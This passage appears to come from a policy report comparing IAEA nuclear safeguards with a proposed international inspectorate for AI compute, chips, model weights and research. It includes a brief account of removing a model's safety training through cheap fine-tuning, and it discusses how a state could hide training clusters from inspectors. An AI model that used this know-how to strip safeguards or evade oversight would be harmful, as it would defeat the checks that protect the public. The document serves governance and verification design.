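Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the store, and d is the number a cheat would have to falsify to obtain one significant quantity. The agency is willing to accept a chance β of missing the diversion.

If inspectors check n items out of N at random, each falsified item has a 1 − n/N chance of escaping detection. The chance that all d falsified items escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

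In a store of 1,000 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, a cheat who wants 8 kg has to empty eight cans, so d is 8. If the agency accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing this, β is 0.1 and inspectors must check about 250 cans. If it accepts a 50 per cent chance, they need to check only about 83. The agency tolerates a higher β where the plant is less sensitive and where it has more confidence in the state. With a β of 0.5, the cheat has a one in two chance of escaping the first inspection, but if the cans are still empty at the next visit and inspectors draw a fresh random sample, the chance of escaping both falls to one in four.

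Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. The approximation hardly matters in this example, because the exact chance of missing all eight cans with a sample of 250 is 9.9 per cent.

A cleverer cheat would take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 80 cans, which also yields 8 kg. With d at 80, inspectors need to check only about 28 cans, but they need instruments that can detect a can that is 10 per cent short. If the cheat takes 1 per cent from each of 800 cans, inspectors need to check only three, but they need very precise measurements to detect the loss. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with slow, accurate ones on a few.

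The sampling plan also assumes that all the cans in a group are equally full. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where their contents vary. A cheat would then start with the fullest cans and need fewer of them. If the six fullest together held 8 kg, the same sample of 250 would miss the diversion about 18 per cent of the time instead of 10.

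This calculation depends on N, the number of items on the operator's list. Inspectors draw their sample from that list, so even checking every item on it would not reveal a building the state never declared.

### After Iraq: looking for what states leave out

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Their earlier inspections had correctly found that the material Iraq declared was in order.

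The safeguards agreement already required Iraq to declare everything, but the agency lacked information about undeclared work and a practical way to get into places where it might be happening. In 1993 its staff began a review, Programme 93+2, which separated possible remedies the agency could adopt under its existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. In 1997 states agreed on the second group as the Model *Additional Protocol*, which each state can sign with the agency.

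A state with an Additional Protocol must report much more than its nuclear material. It must describe its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even when that research involves no nuclear material), every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make key equipment such as centrifuge parts. It must also report exports of that equipment. A hidden programme needs people, machines and suppliers, and the wider declaration gives the agency more places to look for them.

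Inspectors can then visit locations that are supposed to have no nuclear material. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* puts the notice for this *complementary access* at 24 hours, and in some cases as little as two. The agency used it 183 times in 2018. Each visit has to serve one of the purposes in the protocol, and the state may shield commercial secrets, but two hours' notice gives the state little time to clear out a workshop.

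It is hard to clean an enrichment site thoroughly enough to hide the enrichment. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls, benches and clothing. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles to find out how enriched the uranium is. Some laboratories are also developing ways to date the particles. Inspectors used complementary access to visit three sites that Iran had never declared, and found particles of processed uranium there.

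The IAEA can use satellite images without anyone's permission. It bought more than 2,800 of them in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Some come from radar satellites, which work through cloud and at night. Analysts also review trade data and open publications, using software that flags items for a person to check.

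Such pictures can show activity at a site without showing its purpose. After the 2025 war, analysts could see vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the agency saw similar activity at two enrichment sites but said it could not confirm the purpose without access.

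The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that it is optional, so the states most likely to need watching can legally decline it. By the end of June 2025, 144 states had one in force, while 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Iran applied the protocol for several years without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

### Special inspections and challenge inspections

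In theory, the agency can also reach undeclared sites through a *special inspection*. Under any comprehensive safeguards agreement, it can ask for one if it considers the state's information and the routine inspections insufficient for it to do its job. But access beyond the usual locations requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare the inspection essential and urgent, after which the matter becomes a dispute about non-compliance.

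On the public record, the agency has turned to special inspections at undeclared sites only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one, to clear up a plutonium experiment from the communist years. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. When Syria later kept inspectors away from several suspect locations, the agency didn't use the power, probably because a government with something to hide will refuse, leaving the agency with a public confrontation and still no access.

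The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reverses the default by letting any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state can still negotiate over which rooms and papers the inspectors see, and can hold them at the perimeter for several days while it does so.

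On paper, this is about the strongest inspection right in any arms-control treaty, but no state used it in the convention's first 28 years, despite repeated accusations of cheating. The requesting government has to accuse another by name, probably on the basis of intelligence it would rather keep secret. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious and may face a request in return.

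IAEA staff, by contrast, choose complementary access visits themselves as part of their ordinary work, and a visit does not amount to an accusation. They made 183 such visits in a single year under a weaker legal right, while governments made no use of the stronger one. For anyone drafting an inspection clause, who has to request an inspection probably matters more than how broad the right to inspect is.

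### The yearly verdict on each state

Until the 1990s the agency mostly judged plants one by one. Now a group of its staff evaluates each state as a whole. They start by working out how that state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. One route might be to divert declared spent fuel, extract the plutonium secretly at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden one. The group estimates whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Shorter routes and more dangerous materials get more inspections.

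This analysis covers what a state could technically do, not what it intends. Leaving out intentions is partly tactful, because the agency works for the governments it inspects, but it also protects the staff from charges of bias. A country with a large nuclear industry gets more attention than one without, whether or not anyone suspects it of anything.

At the end of each year the agency draws a conclusion for each state. For most, it can conclude only that the *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the staff find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state, they can draw the *broader conclusion* that *all* its nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. This means that staff with fairly wide access looked for a hidden programme and saw no sign of one, which doesn't prove that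 none exists.

The IAEA published its 2024 figures in 2025. Its 2025 figures appear in El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the agency's latest safeguards statement.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States where the agency applied safeguards | 190 | 190 |
| Verification activities in the field | over 3,000 | nearly 3,000 |
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | over 1,300 | over 1,400 |
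| States for which it drew a conclusion | 175 | 179 |
| States with the broader conclusion | 75 | 75 |

Xinhua reports 191 states for 2025. The extra one is probably North Korea, which formally has an agreement but has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

The headline number makes coverage look more even than it is. In mid-2025, 99 of these states had a *small quantities protocol*, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material, so about half the world's states had hardly anything to inspect. An older version of that protocol suspends most of the agency's inspection rights. Eleven states still had it at the end of 2025, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, inspectors see only facilities that those governments have offered. Another 63 states had an Additional Protocol, but the agency had not finished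 evaluating whether anything was undeclared, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The agency could draw no conclusion about material at several Iranian plants.

### Inspectors and money

The agency does this with only 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about 40 days each. Replacing inspectors is slow because new ones take a six-month introductory course, which only 11 people completed in the year to June 2025.

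The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, or a little over €110,000 for each facility and location. Governments add voluntary contributions, and many lend experts and laboratories. The safeguards equipment, some 55,600 items in 59 states and at headquarters, cost more than €259 million. The agency expects that from the late 2020s it will need more money to replace this equipment than members have given in the past.

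The IAEA's workload has grown faster than its number of verification activities. In 2018, inspectors carried out 3,011 activities, when there were 1,314 facilities and locations to cover. By 2025, there were over 1,400 to cover, and the number of activities had fallen to just under 3,000. Remote cameras and better planning explain some of this, so checking has not necessarily become weaker, but the agency is left with little spare capacity.

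Its income is not secure either. The United States and China together owe about 45 per cent of the annual budget, some $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late (nuclear-news, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, 2026). In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon.

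## What an AI inspectorate could and could not check

IAEA inspectors can check a state's declarations because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce, heavy and radioactive. The agency has never had to track what physicists know. An AI agency would also need something that every dangerous project requires and that inspectors can count, locate, seal and recover. The candidates are AI chips, training runs, model weights, and the research that makes training more efficient.

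| | Count | Locate | Seal | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, by serial number | Easy in a large data centre, hard below about 100 chips | Yes, once switched off | Yes, by seizing or destroying them |
| Training runs | Only with access to the data centre | Through the chips | Inspectors can halt a run in progress | No |
| Model weights | No, because copies are identical | Only while the developer keeps them to itself | Only before release | No |
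| Research | No | Partly, through the researchers | Secrecy laws may slow its spread | No |

Timing matters more for AI than for uranium. A bomb contains the uranium that was taken from storage, so recovering that uranium removes the danger. If an agency seizes chips after a training run has finished, the developer still has the model. The agency would therefore have to catch a forbidden run while it was still going, which might give it only a few months.

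### Chips

Inspectors can count AI chips individually, as they do numbered fuel assemblies, whereas they have to measure plutonium in solution. The IAEA's material balance therefore works for chips. A data centre that starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and scraps 1,000 should have 24,000. If inspectors find 23,936, then 64 chips are missing, and the operator can't attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

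The most detailed plan for such accounting comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty, which measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or networked together, would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

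Governments would have 120 days to register every such cluster and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction. This would stop anyone from overstating how much they had thrown away, a familiar trick in nuclear accounting.

New chips would be fairly easy to track because so few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three of its plants support the process used to make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could record chips at the factory and follow them to the data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so the agency would need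 access there too.

Finding the chips that people already own is harder, especially at small sites. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their buildings and power consumption. Intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip limit is therefore far below anything an outsider could reliably detect. To enforce it, the agency would depend on the host government to go through sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and send in the police. That could work well against a company, but a government hiding the chips itself would be unlikely to help.

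Most of the visible capacity is in two countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips and China about 15 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), the leading developers together probably had under half of the world's AI compute. Inspectors who watched only those developers would probably miss most of the world's AI compute, much of which belongs to other companies.

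Uranium is also easier to police than chips because enrichment leaves particles on a plant's walls that inspectors can find years later. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks exactly like one that spent the month answering customers' questions, so an agency that let owners keep using their chips would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

### Training runs and MIRI's thresholds

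MIRI's draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves those below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. A developer planning a run between these limits must report it in advance, give inspectors the training code and supervised access to the data, and wait for their approval. Inspectors check that the run uses only methods from an approved list, and the agency can order a pause if the model begins to look dangerous.

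The ban would have covered several well-known models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in and set the limit low to leave a margin for error. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) choose compute for much the same reason, and add that tests for dangerous capabilities can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then deciding what to do after testing them.

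The 16-chip limit and the FLOP thresholds fit together by simple arithmetic:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Somebody with 16 unmonitored H100 chips could break the reporting rule (10^22 FLOP) within weeks but would need years to break the ban (10^24 FLOP). An H100 can perform up to about 9.9×10^14 operations a second at the precision MIRI uses for its count. Real training runs achieve less, so this estimate assumes 4×10^14 per chip, or 6.4×10^15 for all 16. At that rate, the chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and get 7.3 days and two years, respectively.

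A determined cheat would use more than 16 chips. By the same calculation, 320 chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three months. They would fill forty standard eight-chip servers and cost around $10 million at 2025 prices. The cluster would be twenty times the legal size, yet MIRI's own authors doubt that anyone would find a cluster of that size from outside, which is probably the weakest point in the design.

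A cheater could also split the chips among many small sites and train over the internet. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would ban research into training methods that work that way.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years it is the original amount divided by k^t. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six. It places models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability to compare progress over several years.

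If the compute needed for a job falls threefold a year, a job that takes 16 chips today will take 0.6 of a chip in three years (16 ÷ 27). If it falls sixfold a year, the job will take 0.07 of a chip (16 ÷ 216). The owner of 16 legal, unmonitored chips could then match today's five-year run in 67 days at the slower rate, or in about eight days at the faster one. Progress can also come in jumps. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

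The same arithmetic shows how long a large project stays visible. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. The table gives the number of chips a later developer would need to match the resulting model, also in three months.

| | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 | 32,000 |
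| After one year | 11,000 | 5,400 |
| After two years | 3,600 | 890 |
| After three years | 1,200 | 150 |

Intelligence services could probably find the first cluster. They might well miss one of 150 chips.

Some of this erosion has already happened. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a proposal from OpenAI about how laboratories might limit their own pace. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, said that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss very capable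 models, and said that this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead.

A LessWrong user called the news really bad for treaties that rely on verifying compute (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need, and that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, so it would still cover a model trained with 10^25. But if a company can reach the frontier with less compute than outsiders had assumed, a secret project can probably follow it with less too.

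Regulators can lower a threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than its predecessors. The lower threshold would cover more models, but the number looks manageable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. But the chip limit would have to fall as well. An agency can go from 16 chips to eight, as Scher and colleagues suggest it might, but if it kept dividing the limit by three, it would soon be regulating gaming computers.

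Limits could also be based on measures other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that the later training can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a lower loss of 0.876. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o1. MIRI's count of operations avoids this problem because it includes the later training. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and outside auditors who work inside the company.

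Defenders of compute limits can reply that frontier models still need enormous data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company that wants the best model is therefore likely to build a site that is easy to see, and an inspectorate could watch the projects most likely to reach a new capability first. On the figures in the table, it would have roughly two or three years before a hidden site could copy them. That is enough time to be useful, but a treaty meant to last for decades would also have to slow the improvement of algorithms.

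### Weights that anyone can download

Inspectors can examine the security around a model's weights while the developer keeps them on its own servers, but not after the developer publishes them. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, Gomes reports, and free programs run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. An agency that wanted to recall a published model would have to search every laptop and memory stick in the world, and it could never prove that it had found every copy.

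MIRI's draft concedes this. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but ban anyone from training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP, which would prevent large improvements.

This would do little against misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes hardly any compute. In 2024 Qi and colleagues, whose work Gomes cites, did it with as few as ten training examples for less than 20 cents. The attack also worked on a closed OpenAI model, through the service that lets customers adapt it. OpenAI can close that service, but a publisher cannot stop people from altering a model they have already downloaded.

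An agency would have little time to act between the first appearance of a capability and its public release. The strongest downloadable models come from Chinese laboratories, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI. A capability that inspectors first notice in a closed American model may therefore be available to everyone within months. The same analysis estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from, so a treaty that slowed the leaders would also slow the developers who follow them.

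The agency could realistically control weights only before release. It could require developers to submit a model for testing and forbid them to publish it if it failed. Someone could still steal or leak the weights, and inspectors would then be no more able than the developer to control them.

### Research

MIRI would restrict research because a government cap on compute eventually stops working if algorithms keep improving. Its draft bans or controls work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow applications could continue.

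Researchers are easier to find than ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors would interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects come close to banned research. An earlier MIRI text, *Article IX*, also proposed monitoring their whereabouts. But far more people have relevant knowledge. About 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know enough to train a small model.

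The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a ban of this sort with no inspectors or formal verification process, and the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret weapons programme. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts that defectors exposed the programme. MIRI's draft tries to encourage whistleblowers by offering them and their families asylum and protection from retaliation. This is sensible, since a large secret project needs many employees and any of them might talk. But as Scher and colleagues say, a handful of researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to discover.

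The estimates also assume that people do the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. In late 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre running permitted models was being used to serve customers or to develop better training methods, and no FLOP threshold for training would help them.

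One recent assessment shows how hard inspection could be even at a cooperative company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative from the published version because it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Unlike METR, which Anthropic had invited, an international inspectorate would send staff from rival countries to companies that had not asked for them.

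### Three IAEA tools applied to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, whereas most comparisons between the IAEA and an AI agency concern the institution as a whole. It considers how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

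Krawec rates a public database as the most feasible AI counterpart to the IAEA's tools. The IAEA's Open Source Information System collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or company.

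Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or the results of attempts to break their safeguards. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could strengthen it.

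Krawec gives a low rating to an AI version of the tool most central to safeguards, the itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant. The operator of a data centre would submit a confidential list of every chip, processor, memory unit and network device in it. Any competent operator could compile this list, but the rating is low because no agency has the power to demand it.

The ratings are almost the reverse of what an enforcer would want. A developer with something to hide can avoid press coverage and volunteer nothing, but a compulsory inventory would force it to declare its chips or lie about them in writing. The main obstacle to such an inventory is a lack of legal authority, which better engineering won't fix.

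### Which checks work now

Inspectors could use some methods now if governments let them. Satellites and electricity data can reveal very large sites. Inspectors can compare chips' serial numbers with factory and sales records, install cameras and watch who goes in and out. They can also confirm that chips are switched off, which is easier than working out what running chips are doing.

Inspectors could distinguish training from ordinary use by restricting the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest slow network cables, which would let a data centre serve customers but make large-scale training impractical. New training methods that needed less communication would weaken this check.

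Inspectors could also rerun some of the computations that an operator has declared and recorded, to see whether the results match. An earlier MIRI text, *Article VII*, would have the agency do this at its own facility. Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat very much. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, if an operator had falsified 100 of 10,000 records, checking about 228 at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with the hours the chips had been running, because an operator could leave a forbidden job out of the records.

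The most convenient tools are not yet available. Governments would like chips that report their own use, block connection to an oversized cluster, or stop working without a current licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that not all such mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Writing more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Less secure versions might take months. Until better ones exist, inspectors need regular physical access to the chips, and owners with military or commercial secrets will be reluctant to grant it.

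None of these checks has to be perfect, because an agency can combine them. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what states declare with what inspectors find and what outside sources reveal. If each of five independent checks had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6^5). Only one of these checks has to work, whereas all five steps of enforcement do, so each of those steps lowers the overall chance of success. But the 92 per cent figure holds only if the checks are independent. A government that controls the electricity records, the customs service and the police can defeat several checks at once, which makes satellites and defectors more important.

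Both MIRI texts also say that if the available methods can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. This rule would be expensive, since an idle data centre earns nothing, but it would give the owner a strong reason to help inspectors find a check that works.

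## From a suspected breach to a penalty

When IAEA inspectors catch a state cheating, several other people must act before anyone imposes a penalty. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, lays down the order:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply.
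4. The Board calls on the state to put things right at once.
5. The Board reports the breach to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take the last three steps together or one after another.

If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can ask it to return materials and equipment it received. The agency can also suspend assistance and membership rights, but it can do nothing further on its own.

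These measures hurt only a state that needs the agency's help. In June 1994 the Board suspended non-medical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. In 2007 the Board cut 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects in Iran, and Iran went on installing centrifuges. Asking Iran to return materials would not have helped, because Iran had enriched the uranium itself.

### How much the Board can choose

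The Board does not automatically refer a breach to the Security Council, although under the Statute it "shall" report one. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, calls the Statute "charmingly naive" for assuming that states will quickly put a breach right. Under the safeguards agreements, which states negotiated later, the Board "may" report a breach, but must first give the state every reasonable chance to explain itself. IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance.

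Governments have disagreed over when to use the word "non-compliance". In 2003 the United States pressed the agency's staff to use it for Iran's conduct, hoping this would send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate with Iran and wanted to avoid the term. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked his lawyers, who told him he could choose his own words, and he wrote of "breaches" instead. The Board did not use "non-compliance" about Iran until September 2005.

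The governors on the IAEA's Board represent states with allies and trading partners, and they don't like reporting a fellow member to the UN Security Council. Findlay adds that they may prefer to handle a case themselves rather than give it to a body where five states have vetoes.

The agency's technical work has caused much less argument. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, reviews eight cases that reached the Board. No member state openly challenged the staff's technical findings in any of them, even when members disagreed about how to respond. Designers of an AI agency have good reason to copy this part of the IAEA.

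### Proving a breach and failing to verify compliance

The Board can find that a state has broken its agreement, for example by building a reactor without declaring it. This requires evidence of something the state did or failed to do. The Board can also find that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. It can make this second finding if inspectors don't know where the material is, without accusing anyone of making a bomb.

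The standard safeguards agreement allows the Board to report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. This puts the burden of proof on the state, which has to let inspectors in to clear itself. Without this rule, a government could turn away every inspector and then argue that no breach had been proved.

An AI treaty would need a similar rule even more, because chips keep no trace of past work. MIRI's rule applies the same principle and adds an immediate consequence, which is that owners must switch off unexplained chips. But an innocent state can also fail to prove its innocence, as Iraq did in 2003.

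### Six states in breach

The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts six cases of non-compliance with safeguards. The table shows the delay between the first report to the Board and the Board's report to the Security Council. Most of the dates come from UNIDIR.

| State | How the breach came to light | Time to referral | Security Council's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspections that the Council ordered after the Gulf War | 2 days, July 1991 | Demanded full access, with an oil embargo already in place | Inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme |
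| Romania | A new government reported its predecessor's experiment | Same month, June 1992, for information only | None | Broader conclusion from 2004 |
| North Korea | Inspectors' findings contradicted its declaration | About 2 months, to April 1993 | Called on it to comply in May 1993, but imposed no sanctions until October 2006 | Nuclear tests from 2006, no inspectors since 2009 |
| Libya | The government announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes | About a month, to March 2004, for information only | A statement in April 2004 | Broader conclusion from 2008 |
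| Iran | An exile group exposed secret sites | Almost 3 years, to February 2006 | Demand to stop enriching in July 2006, sanctions from December 2006 | A deal in 2015, a second finding in 2025, still open |
| Syria | Israel bombed its secret reactor | 3 years, to June 2011 | None | Case closed in September 2026 |

The agency's ordinary inspections exposed the breach in only one of the six cases, North Korea. North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but the isotopes in the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In the other five cases, the information came from a confession, foreign intelligence, exiles or a war. None of the six states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so inspectors had fewer ways to look for hidden work than they now have in most countries. Still, an AI agency that relied only on its own inspectors would probably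 miss many breaches, so it would need a lawful way to receive tips from governments and whistleblowers.

Most of the cases that the IAEA's Board referred quickly to the UN Security Council were easy to decide. Iraq had just lost a war, and Romania and Libya had admitted their violations. Iran and Syria denied wrongdoing and had allies on the Board, which took about three years to refer each case. The Board referred North Korea quickly, but the Council did not impose sanctions until 13 years later.

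The Board has also declined to report some breaches to the Security Council. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Around the same time, the agency found that Egypt had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material and facilities. Leniency was reasonable because the experiments were small and both governments then cooperated, but it leaves the Board open to the complaint that it favors America's allies.

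Findlay found that the Board had become steadily less willing to declare states non-compliant. In 1993, 28 of its 35 members voted to find North Korea in breach. In 2005, 22 voted to find Iran in breach, and in 2011 only 17 did so for Syria. Findlay attributed the decline partly to a split between Western and non-aligned states and partly to evidence that had become harder to interpret.

The Syrian case stayed open for 15 years after the finding. The agency could say only that the building Israel had destroyed in 2007 was "very likely" a reactor, because Syria had levelled the site and would not answer questions. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The inspectors watched workers dig up 73 tonnes of uranium metal at a site Syria had never declared, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) reports. On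 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously closed the case.

As late as 2019, the agency could still conclude that all of Syria's *declared* nuclear material was in peaceful use. This conclusion was correct, but it did not cover the 73 tonnes.

Romania, Libya and Syria disclosed their breaches after their governments fell or changed policy. Sanctions and threats may well have influenced Libya, but no determined government in the six cases stopped because of a finding by the Board.

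### The inspectors who could go anywhere

After 1991, inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the IAEA has anywhere else. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out the following February. In April 1991 the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

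UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy documents, question officials and take samples. They flew over Iraq in helicopters, and the United States lent them a U-2 spy plane. They could also destroy weapons, which no IAEA inspector can do under a safeguards agreement. By 1998 they had overseen the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and of Iraq's main biological weapons plant.

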